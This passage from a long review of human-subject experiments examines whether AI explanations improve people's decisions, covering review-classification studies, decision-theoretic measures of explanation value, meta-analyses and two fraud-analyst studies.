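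The chess evidence is weaker. Shymanski and colleagues discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts because people had not finished them, had taken too long or had made too many mistakes. That left 20 to 25 people in each group. Only about 30 people per group answered the survey, so it could have missed a real difference in ratings. The screen also blurred briefly whenever an explanation appeared, which may have annoyed people.

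The choice of comparison group mattered in both experiments. In the chess test, useful explanations beat placebos but did not significantly beat no explanation. In the Social Security test, they significantly beat no explanation on the bonus people earned, but not on average error (p = 0.073). In both tests, people given placebos had the worst average scores, though not significantly worse than people given no explanation. If a placebo wastes people's time, comparing the real explanation only with the placebo will make it look more helpful than it is, so an experiment needs both a placebo group and a group with no explanation. Other researchers have used random explanations as placebos in studies of fraud analysts and of people trying to spot deceptive reviews.

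Unlike the meals experiment, the calculator and chess experiments can't separate prediction from decision. The right answer was always the system's answer, so learning to predict the system was the same as learning to do the task, and people never had to decide whether to overrule it.

Even so, the ratings seem to depend on how pleasant the AI is to use and how well people think they did, and only loosely on the content of the explanation. Designers can also manipulate the ratings. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when its explanations were misleading than when they truthfully revealed its bias.

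### Proxy tasks and ratings as cheap first filters

Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that realistic experiments take time and money and may slow down research. They call for cheaper tests that correctly predict how people will perform with a system in real use. Their own proxy task took seven minutes and cost $2 per participant.

The best argument for a proxy task is that failing it may be more informative than passing it. If people learn nothing about a model when they have to study an explanation of it, they are unlikely to learn more when they can ignore the explanation. Passing shows only that people can use the explanation, and they may not use it in practice. The apartment formula, for example, passed the proxy task easily but did not improve people's decisions.

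This argument has exceptions, because an explanation can improve a decision without making the model more predictable, for instance by drawing attention to an unusual feature of the case. The warning about strange apartments did this without giving any information about the formula. In the meals experiment, prediction scores also did not distinguish examples from ingredient lists, and since everyone in the proxy task saw explanations, we can't tell from the scores whether either type helped.

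The usefulness of a proxy task as a filter depends on how often its results match those of the decision task. Suppose a team has 20 explanation designs, four of which would improve decisions. A proxy test costs $500 per design and a reliable test with experts costs $20,000, so testing every design with experts would cost $400,000. If three of the four good designs and five of the others pass the proxy test, the team can test only those eight with experts and find three good designs for a total of $170,000. But if passing the proxy test is unrelated to improving decisions, the eight designs that pass will include only one or two good ones on average, for the same money. The meals experiment compared just two designs, far too few to tell which of these cases is more realistic.

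For some purposes, predicting the model's output is the real task. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention field workers who have to apply a decision rule themselves. An auditor who wants to know where a model will fail also needs to predict its outputs.

Researchers can also use ratings as a filter, discarding only the explanations that people find confusing or unbearable. Hoffman and colleagues' questionnaire could separate decent explanations from very poor ones, and an explanation that everyone dislikes may go unread. Using ratings to choose the best explanation is much riskier. In the decision task about meals, a team that kept only the explanation people preferred would have discarded the examples, which helped people catch more of the AI's mistakes.

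## Hotel, book and beer reviews: could any explanation have helped?

When an explanation fails to improve people's decisions, the explanation may be poor, or the task may leave little room for improvement. Two experiments with online reviews got opposite results, and a later reanalysis estimated how much room for improvement each task left.

### Fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Half of the 1,600 reviews came from TripAdvisor, and other Mechanical Turk workers had written the rest as fakes. The AI was a simple model that gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. After training on 80% of the reviews, it classified 87% of the remaining 320 correctly.

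Each worker practised on three reviews and then judged 20, earning five cents per review and a two-cent bonus for each correct answer. Each condition had 80 workers. Some saw a heat map that shaded the ten words with the largest weights but didn't show whether a word counted towards "fake" or "genuine". Others saw the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake one from the training data.

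| What workers saw with the review | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| AI's answer | 61.9% |
| AI's answer and similar reviews | 69.7% |
| AI's answer and heat map | 72.5% |
| AI's answer and a statement that it is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Workers who saw an explanation but not the AI's answer did only slightly better than those who saw the review alone. One worker noticed that "my" and "I" were common in the fake practice review and looked for them in the others. Lai and Tan suspect that the highlighting might not have helped at all without the practice reviews.

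Showing workers a heat map with the AI's answer raised their accuracy by more than ten points, but replacing the heat map with one sentence about the AI's accuracy worked slightly better. The workers were guessing when they judged alone, so anything that made them agree with the AI more often would help. With heat maps, they followed the AI 78.7% of the time. Because the AI was right 87% of the time, following it that often at random would give an accuracy of 0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13, or about 71%. The workers got 72.5% right, so very little of their success came from knowing when to follow the AI.

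Workers also followed the AI without a good reason. Those who read the false statement that it was 50% accurate followed it more than those who read nothing about its accuracy, even though 50% accuracy would have made its answers worthless. The effect disappeared when the statement added that the AI was correct 5 out of 10 times.

### Giving people a chance to beat the AI

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in eight earlier experiments, including the ones on hotel reviews, apartment prices and meals. Explanations had apparently helped people, but the AI alone would have been more accurate than the person and AI together.

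The researchers therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Each then had more chances to correct the other's mistakes, and people couldn't get an excellent score by copying the AI. In pilot tests, people working alone judged whether reviews were positive or negative with 87% accuracy for beers and 85% for books. The researchers then selected 50 unambiguous reviews of each kind so that the AI got 84% right. They also used 20 questions from a preparation book for the American law school admission test, on which the AI scored 65% and people about 67%.

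The researchers recruited 1,626 Mechanical Turk workers. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence (for example, 62.7%), and other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME highlighted words that supported the AI's answer, or words that supported each possible answer. An "adaptive" version showed both sides only when the AI was unsure. In another version, one of the researchers chose the phrases to highlight. For the law questions, the explanations were short written arguments. Workers learned after every answer whether they were right, and those who judged reviews earned an extra bonus if they scored above 90%.

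People who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89% of the beer reviews right, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. When highlights supporting the AI's answer were added, accuracy was 88%. In all three tasks, people with the AI's help were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but no explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing just the answer and confidence.

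Explanations generally made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI misjudged a book review, people did about 5% better with the one-sided highlights than when they saw only the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy to see, so people learned to rely on it less.

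The phrases chosen by a researcher were popular but no more effective. For beer reviews, 70% of people who saw these phrases called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

Relative accuracy may not be the only reason the results differed from those for the hotel reviews. Lai and Tan compared explanations with a bare answer, while Bansal and colleagues compared them with an answer plus a confidence score, which is harder to beat. The workers who judged sentiment also understood the task and got constant feedback. The experiment measured only accuracy, but about three in ten of the people who mentioned using the highlights said it helped them read faster, which could be valuable in a job with thousands of reviews.

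It may also have mattered that workers saw the AI's answer before forming their own, which makes it hard to think independently. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses data from both experiments to argue for having people and the AI judge independently and then combining their answers.

### How much is the case information worth?

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose calculating how much an explanation could help before testing it on anyone. Their method comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, and it starts by defining a decision problem, which has four parts:

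- the actions a person can choose, such as calling a review fake or genuine
- the possible states of the world, here that the review really is fake or really is genuine
- a score u(a, s) for taking action a when the state is s, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one
- the probabilities, meaning how common each state is and how it goes together with what the person can see

Someone who knows these probabilities but sees nothing about the individual case can only give the same answer every time. The best average score they can get is

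R₀ = maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

where E is the average over all cases and maxₐ means choosing the action that makes this average as high as possible.

An ideal reasoner who also sees the case information x, such as the text of the review, can choose the best action for each x. This gives

R(X) = Eₓ[ maxₐ E[u(a, s) | x] ]

The difference, R(X) − R₀, is the theoretic value of explanation. It is the most anyone could gain by moving from always giving the best fixed answer to using the case information perfectly.

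Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 reviews are fake. Someone who labels every review genuine gets 90% right. The only useful clue in the text is that some reviews repeatedly praise the hotel's name.

| Reviews | Fake | Genuine | Best answer to "Is it fake?" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the name | 35 | 15 | Yes | 35 |
| Don't repeat it | 65 | 885 | No | 885 |

Someone making ideal use of the text would get 920 reviews right, or 92%. The theoretic value is therefore two percentage points, and no explanation can add more for someone who already scores 90%, however faithful or well designed.

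A person who suspects too many reviews and scores 80% could gain up to twelve points. But they could gain ten of those points without any explanation, if they were told that nine in ten reviews are genuine and that "no" is the best default answer. Guo and colleagues regard a gain larger than the theoretic value as a sign of a badly designed task.

The theoretic value depends on the task, not the explanation, so it is the same for a heat map, a set of examples or a paragraph of prose. If it is small compared with the score of the best fixed answer, researchers should look for another task before recruiting participants.

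### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from a heat map

Guo and colleagues also prove that most explanations are useless to an ideal reasoner. A heat map z is the result of a calculation on the input x and the AI's output ŷ. Once x and ŷ are known, z is fixed, so seeing it can't change the probability that the review is fake:

p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ)

If the probabilities stay the same, so do the best action and the expected score. For the same reason, the AI's answer is redundant if the reasoner already has all the information that went into it. In the invented example, an ideal reasoner already knows that 70% of the reviews that repeat the hotel's name are fake, so shading the name adds no information.

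However, a reader may miss the repetition in the review, or notice it without knowing what it means. The heat map can then make information in the text easier to use. It can also help the reader judge whether to follow the AI, because someone who sees that the AI relied on "the" and "Chicago" may reasonably doubt its answer.

Both require some knowledge of how the words relate to the truth. Without it, a person has no basis for judging the AI's answer or its explanation. The worker who looked for "my" and "I" had learned a little of this from a practice review, which fits Lai and Tan's suspicion that the practice was essential.

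A person without such knowledge needs information that bears directly on the truth, such as the probability that the AI is correct. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about the framework, Jessica Hullman finds it ironic that people often don't count such information as part of explainable AI. If we do count it, the comparison group in Bansal and colleagues' experiment already had an explanation, and the experiment tested whether a second one helped.

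### What people already use, and what they gain

The theoretic value can be large even when people already use nearly all of the case information, so Guo and colleagues define a second quantity, the human-complementary value. Researchers collect the decisions A that people make without the explanation, then calculate R(A), the score of an ideal reasoner who sees only those decisions and knows how often they are right. The human-complementary value is R(X) − R(A), the value of the case information that people's decisions don't already reflect.

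Suppose a moderator calls 40 of the 1,000 reviews fake and is right about 26 of them. The ideal reasoner would copy every decision and get 912 right, so R(A) is 91.2% and an explanation could add at most 0.8 percentage points.

Another moderator calls 300 reviews fake, is correct on 60 of those, and scores 72% overall. A review that this moderator calls fake is still probably genuine, so the ideal reasoner ignores the moderator's decisions, answers "no" every time and scores 90%. The moderator is 20 points below the 92% ideal, but the human-complementary value is two points. The other 18 points come from the moderator's poor use of the basic odds.

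The third quantity, the behavioural value, is measured in an experiment as the average score of people who get the explanation minus the average score of people who get the same material without it. This is the usual comparison with an advice-only condition, but the other two values give it a scale, so that a one-point gain is impressive if only two points were available and disappointing if 40 were.

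### The two experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues calculated these values for the hotel, book and beer reviews. The table shows the behavioural values, where 0.10 means ten percentage points of accuracy.

| Reviews | Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | Heat map | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Hotels | Similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Hotels | Random heat map | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
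| Books | Highlights for the AI's answer | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| Books | Highlights for both answers | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Beers | Highlights for the AI's answer | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| Beers | Highlights for both answers | −0.02 | −0.03 to −0.01 |

The adaptive highlights and the phrases chosen by a researcher also changed accuracy by no more than a point.

The hotel workers had a lot of room to improve, since those who saw only the AI's answer captured about a fifth of the theoretic value. The heat maps and similar reviews were informative even without the review being judged. An ideal reasoner who saw only one of them could obtain 40 to 50% of the theoretic value.

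With book and beer reviews, people already used most of the information. An ideal reasoner could learn almost nothing about the sentiment from the explanations that it couldn't already infer from people's decisions, though one type of highlight on the book reviews added a little. Guo and colleagues conclude that their method would have predicted the failure before the experiment.

This explains well why the hotel reviews offered more opportunity, but the claim about prediction is less convincing because Guo and colleagues already knew both results. Their near-zero figures also describe what the explanations reveal by themselves, while their theory says that explanations can work by helping people use the text. People who saw the AI's confidence scored 89% on the beer reviews, which the researchers had chosen to be unambiguous, so up to eleven more points may have been available. An explanation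 that exposed more of the AI's mistakes might have gained some of those points.

### What the random heat maps imply

The placebo heat maps, which highlighted randomly chosen words, produced a gain of seven points, compared with ten for the real heat maps. So perhaps two thirds of the benefit did not depend on which words the AI had used.

The likely cause is that any highlighting makes the AI look more credible. Workers followed its answer 73.4% of the time with random heat maps and 78.7% with real ones, both significantly more often than with the bare answer. The difference between the two kinds of heat map was also significant, so which words were highlighted had some effect. But the intervals for their accuracy gains overlap, and the extra three points from real heat maps may be partly chance.

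Colin and colleagues' placebo didn't help subjects in the husky test. They had to predict the AI's answer without seeing it, so being more willing to agree with it couldn't improve their scores. In the hotel task, agreeing with the AI more often was the easiest way to improve. If the AI had been less accurate than its users, agreeing more often would probably have lowered their accuracy.

A positive behavioural value therefore doesn't show that people understood anything. Lai and Tan also found that workers with real heat maps did not follow the AI's correct answers significantly more often than its incorrect ones.

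### What researchers need to know to calculate these values

The calculation needs cases with known answers. These are easy to get with TripAdvisor reviews and commissioned fakes, but a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

The calculation also needs a scoring rule. In the invented example, the clue in the text reduces mistakes by a fifth, from 100 to 80. If missing a fake is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the penalty is 900 points for the best fixed answer and 600 for ideal use of the clue, a reduction of a third. When the right scoring rule is uncertain, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the value for a range of rules and reporting the lowest result.

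That doesn't help when nobody can define a good decision, and Doshi-Velez and Kim think explanations are most useful in those cases. A loan officer who learns from an explanation that the model penalises single mothers may approve a loan that the scoring rule counts as a mistake. Hullman agrees that a fuller theory should cover badly specified problems.

A doctor may beat the supposed ideal by using information the AI can't see, such as noticing that a patient is out of breath. Guo and colleagues therefore treat the doctor's decisions as additional evidence. If adding these decisions to the AI's input improves the ideal reasoner's score, the doctor must know something that input doesn't contain, and the higher score becomes the new ceiling. This method still misses anything the doctor knew but would have used only after seeing an explanation.

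Finally, text and images make the ideal score hard to estimate. Every review is unique, so a reasoner who had seen each one once with its answer could memorise them all and appear perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar reviews and checking that the score holds on cases they had set aside. But people in the experiments read the actual reviews and may notice something that the grouping removed, so the calculated score is not a guaranteed ceiling. The sentiment experiments also used only 50 reviews each, and the researchers had to recreate the explanations for the hotel reviews because the published data didn't include them.

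### What the meta-analyses add

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It analyzed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers, and 142 of those effect sizes (38%) come from conditions with explanations. One experiment can supply many effect sizes, for example if it tests several displays and measures both speed and accuracy. Guo and colleagues mistakenly describe this as an analysis of 370 studies, about half of them with explanations.

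Each effect size is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| People with AI, compared with | Explanation (142 effect sizes) | No explanation (228 effect sizes) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever was better | −0.25 | −0.21 |

Neither difference between the columns is significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to put less emphasis on explanations and study other factors, such as whether the person or the AI is better at the task alone. In one experiment they cite, which used the same design and AI accuracy for several tasks, people scored 55% alone on fake hotel reviews, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%.

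The number of effect sizes makes the result on explanations look stronger than it is, because it mostly comes from comparing different experiments, which also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. If researchers tend to add explanations to harder tasks, for example, the averages could hide a real benefit. An analysis limited to experiments with both an explanation group and an advice-only group would test much more directly whether explanations help.

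*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer analysis by the same team, suggests the opposite. AI agents searched for and read experiments on generative AI, then extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People gained more from AI, compared with working alone, when it provided an explanation (p = 0.002). This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of factors they examined. It also compared people using AI with people who had none, so it can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. When AI writes text, the explanation may even contain part of the work the person needs.

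### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. An AI says that a route exists from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, the person can follow it and see within seconds whether it crosses a wall. This check works whether or not the drawing reflects how the AI found its answer, so Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to this kind of decision. However, the check can only confirm the AI's answer, not refute it, because a faulty route doesn't prove that no route exists.

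A heat map on a hotel review doesn't let readers check the AI's answer, because knowing that the AI gave weight to "my" doesn't establish that the review is fake. But a sentence from a trustworthy source can settle a factual question, such as when a bridge opened.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier papers and ask whether people with the AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone. People with the AI did better in all five cases where Fok and Weld judge that the explanation allowed verification. They did better in only three of the other 24 cases, which include Bansal and colleagues' sentiment and law tasks, and in those three, advice with a confidence score was enough.

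The pattern is striking, though Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were available. At least one entry is also doubtful. They count a trivia experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber as a success, but an earlier paper by Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, lists what appears to be the same experiment among those where the AI alone did better than people working with it. The test is also demanding, since Lai and Tan's heat maps count as a failure because workers stayed below the AI's 87% accuracy, even though the workers' accuracy rose by ten points.

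Guo and colleagues reply that verification is too narrow a requirement. An explanation that proves nothing can still help if it is related to the truth and the person can combine it with the case and the AI's answer. For example, a moderator who knows that people who write fake hotel reviews often write about themselves may learn something from a shaded "my", even though many real guests use the word. On this view, verification is the special case in which the explanation itself reveals the correct answer.

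The reply seems right in theory, and Fok and Weld describe verification as a matter of degree. But the hotel experiment is weak evidence that people use explanations in the way Guo and colleagues describe, because random words produced most of the same gain. An explanation that people can check is still the safer choice for designers when the task allows one. Tasks that involve predicting the future, such as whether a borrower will repay, usually don't allow such an explanation.

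## Fraud analysts: two studies of the same job with different conclusions

An online shop often learns that a purchase was fraudulent only when the card's real owner disputes the charge, so an explanation can rarely show whether an order is fraudulent while it is waiting for approval. Two studies tested whether explanations help fraud analysts, who have to decide without knowing. Both studies used the same large merchant, fraud model and three analysts, and they had some of the same researchers.

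The merchant's model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. It gives every purchase a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The system approves purchases that score below 500 (82.1% of the total) and declines those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts review the ones in between, plus some that the merchant's own rules flag, so they spend most of their time on cases where the model's score is inconclusive. They see the addresses, the items, the buyer's device and approximate location, and the history of the card or account.

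### The first study: half the purchases were fraudulent

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) was written by researchers at Feedzai, the company that supplied the fraud-detection system. They gave the analysts 1,300 past purchases from the review band, half of them fraudulent. The analysts judged 200 from the data alone, then 200 with the model's score as well, and then 900 with the score and an explanation. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for tree-based models. Each explanation listed the six features that had affected the score most, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it.

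| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Genuine purchases declined | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

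The analysts were most accurate and slowest with the data alone. With the score, they were about 15 seconds faster per purchase but 11 points less accurate (p = 0.08, significant at the study's threshold of 0.10). With explanations, accuracy was 5.5 to 8.7 points higher than with the score alone, but none of these gains was significant.

The analysts' accuracy of 51% was about what they would have achieved by tossing a coin, probably partly because half the purchases in the sample were fraudulent. They declined only about a fifth to a quarter of the purchases, which would be reasonable if fraud were as rare as in their normal work. But when half the purchases are fraudulent, someone who declines 22 out of 100 can get at most 72 right, even if every purchase they decline is a fraud.

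The three methods often gave different reasons for the same score. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared less than a quarter of their listed features. LIME used only 34 of the 111 available features, and one feature appeared in 90% of its explanations. The analysts were less likely to credit LIME than the other two methods with helping them decide faster.

### What the second study changed

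Amarasinghe and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Feedzai, thought this set-up differed from the real job in ways that could make the results misleading. In 2022 they reported a new experiment with the same analysts, using purchases the analysts had not seen before.

The second study restored the real fraud rate of the review band, 15%. This makes the task more realistic but leaves only about 75 frauds to learn from in 500 purchases, instead of 250. Researchers in other fields still use balanced samples for this reason. For example, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (2025) used equal numbers of cases with and without cancer to reduce the burden on its 17 radiologists.

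Analysts could now escalate a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, as they can at work. The senior colleague might do more research or phone the customer. The researchers assumed that escalating always leads to the right decision but takes ten minutes.

There were also two placebo conditions. One showed randomly chosen features as if they had determined the score. The other showed irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the time of purchase or the last two digits of the buyer's internet address.

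Each of the seven conditions had 500 purchases, compared with 200 or 300 in the earlier study. The analysts answered the same questions in every condition and gave interviews at the end.

### Percent dollar regret

The last change was to measure money instead of accuracy. Accuracy treats a mistake on a $10 purchase like one on a $1,000 purchase, and treats turning away an honest customer like shipping goods to a thief. Amarasinghe and colleagues instead used percent dollar regret (PDR), the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have earned:

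PDR = Σᵢ [(β + δλ)Bᵢ + αMᵢ]vᵢ / Σᵢ (1 + λ)Gᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is the price of purchase i. Bᵢ is 1 if the analyst blocked a genuine purchase, Mᵢ is 1 if the analyst missed a fraud, and Gᵢ is 1 if the purchase is genuine. Otherwise they are 0. The other symbols are estimates for this merchant:

- λ = 3: a customer's future purchases are worth three times the present one.
- β = 0.5: the chance that a blocked customer doesn't complete the purchase another way.
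- δ = 0.1: the chance that a blocked customer never comes back.
- α = 3: a missed fraud costs three times the price, including card fees, possible penalties and the further fraud it attracts. (The paper lists this as −3 because it is negative revenue.)

Blocking a genuine purchase therefore costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times its price, and approving one earns four times its price in the long run.

Suppose two analysts review the same five purchases:

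| Price | Truth | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | Genuine | Approves | Declines |
| $100 | Genuine | Approves | Declines |
| $150 | Genuine | Approves | Approves |
| $200 | Genuine | Approves | Approves |
| $100 | Fraud | Approves | Declines |

Analyst A gets four of the five right and B gets three. But A's one mistake costs 3 × $100 = $300, while B's two mistakes cost 0.8 × $150 = $120. Perfect decisions would have earned 4 × $500 = $2,000, so A's regret is 15% and B's is 6%. The merchant would therefore prefer to employ B, even though A is more accurate.

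The best decision also depends on the measure. To maximise accuracy, an analyst should decline a purchase if it is more likely than not to be fraudulent. To minimise regret, the analyst should decline it once the chance of fraud exceeds 0.8/3.8, or about 21%. At the real fraud rate, someone who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition of the second study. But assuming that frauds and genuine purchases have the same average price, they would lose about 13% of the possible revenue, more than the analysts lost in any condition.

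The researchers chose the weights after the experiment, using sales data and the analysts' advice. Choosing a measure after seeing the data can produce a preferred result. However, they also tried many other combinations, for example with a missed fraud costing from one to six times the price, and found no significant differences in regret between conditions under any of them.

### Faster with the score, slower with explanations

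| What the analysts saw | Regret | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Escalated | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
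| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

The score made the analysts more accurate (p = 0.03) and 28 seconds faster, but did not significantly reduce regret. About 22 of the 28 seconds came from a 3.7-percentage-point drop in escalations, each of which carried a ten-minute penalty.

Adding explanations to the score did not significantly change regret, accuracy or escalations. SHAP slowed the analysts down by 16 seconds (p = 0.01) and TreeInterpreter by 14 (p = 0.03). Regret was about the same with real explanations as with placebos. Analysts shown LIME explanations had the highest accuracy and the highest regret, much like analyst A, though neither difference was significant.

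The analysts nevertheless felt better informed. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, and of 27 to 36% with real explanations. When the explanations were placebos, they rated the information poorly, so they could tell something was wrong, but their decisions were about as good as before. LIME, which had done badly in the first study's questionnaire, now got the highest ratings for confidence and quality of information, though the questions were different.

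Explanations might still help the analysts. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports 90% intervals for the analysts' regret. The interval runs from 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone, for which the paper gives a regret of 9.2% instead of 8.9%, and from 7.8% to 11.6% with SHAP. If we treat the two as independent, the effect of SHAP could be anything from a reduction of about 2.4 points to an increase of about 3.4. A reduction of 2.4 points would eliminate about a quarter of the losses.

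Martin and colleagues also calculated how well the fraud model would have done by itself on the purchases in each condition. Its regret was 10.2% on the TreeInterpreter purchases, 10.9% on the SHAP ones, 13.3% on those with the score alone and 16.4% on the LIME ones. So the LIME purchases may have been harder by chance. Analysts with LIME improved on the model by almost five points, and analysts with TreeInterpreter by almost nothing, which is nearly the reverse of their ranking by regret. The researchers could have reduced this problem by rotating the purchases, so that one analyst saw a purchase with SHAP, another with LIME and the third with the score alone.

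### Why the conclusions differ

The two studies disagree less than the second one suggests, because neither found a significant benefit from explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the first study attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations, but Jesus and colleagues report that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The studies conflict more clearly on the score itself, which lowered accuracy in the first study and raised it in the second.

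The fraud rate explains part of the difference. If only 15% of the purchases in the first study had been fraudulent, and the analysts had still caught the same share of frauds and declined the same share of genuine purchases, their accuracy would have been about 77% with the data alone, 72% with the score, and 78 to 80.5% with explanations. They would then have been more accurate with explanations than with the data alone.

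But explanations still have an advantage of six to eight points over the score after this calculation. They also keep an advantage when the results are measured in money. If all purchases had the same price, regret in the first study would have been about 14% with the score alone and about 12% with explanations. So the arithmetic of the two most prominent changes can't by itself explain why the advantage disappeared.

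Chance could well explain the different conclusions. The 51% accuracy with the score alone comes from only 200 purchases, so its 90% interval extends about six points in each direction. If that figure was low by chance, whatever was tested next would have looked like an improvement. The analysts may also have behaved differently when fraud was as common as they expected, or when they could escalate difficult cases.

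Practice could also have affected the results. Both studies gave analysts the data alone, then added the score, then the explanations. In the first study, the analysts may have improved in the last stage because they had got used to the score. In the second, the analysts saw SHAP explanations first and placebos last, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that by then the analysts had learned to ignore unhelpful explanations. Because the second study changed so much at once, we can't tell which change mattered. An experiment that varied only the fraud rate would be more informative.

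### What three analysts can show

Both studies assigned purchases to conditions at random, but every analyst took part in every condition. In *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, Hillis and Schartz (2018) discuss this kind of design in radiology, where a few readers often judge many scans. If the analysis treats the readers as fixed, the results apply to new cases judged by the same readers. To generalise to other readers as well, they recommend at least four readers, and preferably more.

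Having only three analysts is not a serious limitation for the merchant, because they were all the analysts available for the job. The explanations took time and brought no visible benefit, which is a good reason for the merchant not to show them by default. But the results are weak evidence about how other analysts would respond, because one person's habit can have a large effect on an average of three. In the interviews, one analyst said that explanations could point to data worth checking, another ignored them when they made no sense, and the third carefully read and checked them.

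The 2024 version of the paper by Amarasinghe and colleagues reports that explanations still slowed decisions after a statistical adjustment for differences between the analysts. The adjustment rules out some other causes of the slowdown, such as a slow analyst happening to judge more of the purchases with explanations. But the study had only three analysts, and the adjustment can't show how explanations would affect others.

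*Small is beautiful* (Smith and Little, 2018) defends experiments with few participants, arguing that each person can serve as a separate replication. This works best when each person completes many trials. Here each analyst judged about 167 purchases per condition, about 25 of them fraudulent, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate change in how well one analyst caught fraud.

### Does the result apply to other jobs?

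The exact figures almost certainly don't apply elsewhere, because they depend on this merchant's costs, on a model that sends analysts only uncertain cases, and on explanations that list six features. The analysts also got no feedback during the experiment. At work they regularly learn about their mistakes, so they might gradually learn to use the explanations. The analysts suggested showing how the highlighted features related to their team's past decisions, which none of the three methods did.

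The finding is more useful as a counterexample. A developer who claims that popular explanation methods generally help experts has to explain why they didn't visibly help these experts. An earlier experiment also found little benefit. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, asked 102 machine learning students to check a model's claims that certain people earned more than $50,000 a year. The students were right 59% of the time with the model's confidence score and 61% after they also saw SHAP explanations. The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of more than five points. However, the students answered each case before seeing the explanation and again afterward, and people may be reluctant to change an answer they have just given.

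A shop might now consider giving the uncertain cases to a language model instead. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) tested such an agent on simulated payments. It got 65.0% right, compared with 71.7% for a simple cut-off on the fraud model's score. When the agent disagreed with the fraud model, it usually changed a correct decision to a wrong one, and it gave a coherent reason each time. This test also used a balanced sample and measured accuracy, so the comparison might be different with real fraud rates and costs.

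### Peer review: a proxy test first

Testing explanations on fraud analysts was hard to organise because the analysts had to take time off from their normal work. Chen and Talwalkar, two of the Carnegie Mellon researchers, write in a 2023 blog post that their group therefore began its next project with a proxy task. The real task in that project was choosing scientists to review a submitted paper. Conference organisers often use a model that scores how well each candidate's publications match the paper, and a senior scientist makes the final choice.

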